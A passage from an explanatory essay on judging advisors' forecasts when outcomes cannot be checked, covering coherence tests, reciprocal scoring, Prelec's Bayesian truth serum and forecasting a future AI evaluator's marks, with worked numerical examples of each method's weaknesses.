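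Failing a test is more informative than passing one. If an advisor gives a launch a 70% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure, the firm can tell without market research that at least one of those numbers is wrong, and that the two forecasts are off by at least ten percentage points in total. Similarly, if rewording a case reverses the recommendation 20% of the time, at least 10% of the answers are wrong, unless the two options are equally good. Coherence tests can therefore set a minimum for an advisor's error rate, but not a maximum.

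The minimum can also be a poor guide to which advisor is better. If the true chance of success is 70%, an advisor who puts success at 70% and failure at 40% is much closer to the truth than one who puts them at 40% and 60%, although only the second is coherent. The firm would do better to ask the first advisor to explain the contradiction than to hire the second. The explanation may show which estimate the advisor thought about less.

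An advisor's answers may seem to contradict each other only because the second question contained a new fact, or because the advisor understood "success" differently each time. A tester has to rule out these explanations before blaming the advisor, which is much easier when the two questions differ by one number than when they describe a company in two different ways.

### Questions that never resolve

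To catch an advisor who is consistently wrong, the firm has to compare the advisor's answers with something other than the advisor's own answers. No result will ever show how much waiting improved the product's chances, so for questions like this, several methods use other people's judgements instead.

In 2021 the economist Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. The firm could divide its forecasters into two groups that don't communicate, and score each person by how close their answer is to the other group's median. Anyone who expects the other group to be well informed and looking for the truth has good reason to look for it too.

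The method can penalize a forecaster for being better informed. Suppose both groups think that waiting raised the chance of success by 20 percentage points, but one forecaster has seen a confidential test of the product and knows that the figure was 5. If the penalty is the square of the distance from the other group's median, answering 20 brings no penalty and answering 5 brings a penalty of 15² = 225. A forecaster who wants a good score will therefore answer 20 despite knowing it is wrong.

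Dražen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, published in 2004, tries to avoid rewarding people for joining the majority. Each person answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer earns

ln(share who gave it / share that people predicted),

where the predicted share is a kind of average, the geometric mean. A separate payment rewards accurate predictions. Suppose 60% of a large panel of analysts say that the firm should wait, but the panel predicted 70%. Saying "wait" earns ln(0.6/0.7) = −0.15, while saying "launch" earns ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.29. The minority does better because its answer was more common than people expected.

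This encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An analyst who favours launching usually expects that view to have more support than the rest of the panel expects, and so expects the honest answer to be surprisingly common. Prelec's proof that honesty is the best strategy assumes a large group whose members start from the same general assumptions.

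An answer can be surprisingly common and still be false. Suppose most of the analysts have read the same flawed market survey, and each thinks that few others have seen it. Then 80% might say "wait" when the panel had predicted that 60% would. Each of them would score ln(0.8/0.6) = 0.29, while an analyst who spotted the flaw and said "launch" would score ln(0.2/0.4) = −0.69. Copies of one language model would make an especially poor panel for either method, because they are likely to make many of the same mistakes.

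Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting methods, has proposed using a later judge instead. An adviser recommends a strategy today, and everyone agrees that in ten years the most trusted AI evaluator available will give it a numerical mark. The evaluation could also wait until an AI system reaches an agreed standard. In the meantime, forecasters predict the mark. If they expect the memo that recommends waiting to get 72 out of 100 and the one that recommends launching to get 64, the firm can use those forecasts now. The forecasters' scores depend on how close their predictions were to the eventual marks.

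A later evaluator may find an error that everyone makes today, which the other two methods can't do. But the forecasters are predicting the evaluator's verdict rather than the truth. If they expect the evaluator to overrate caution by ten points, they should add ten points to the memo that recommends waiting. In this example, those ten points alone could have put that memo ahead.

The evaluator could also have outcome bias, so the forecasters would partly be predicting the product's sales. Giving the evaluator only the decision record would help, but it would not remove errors the evaluator had learned from today's analysts or models.
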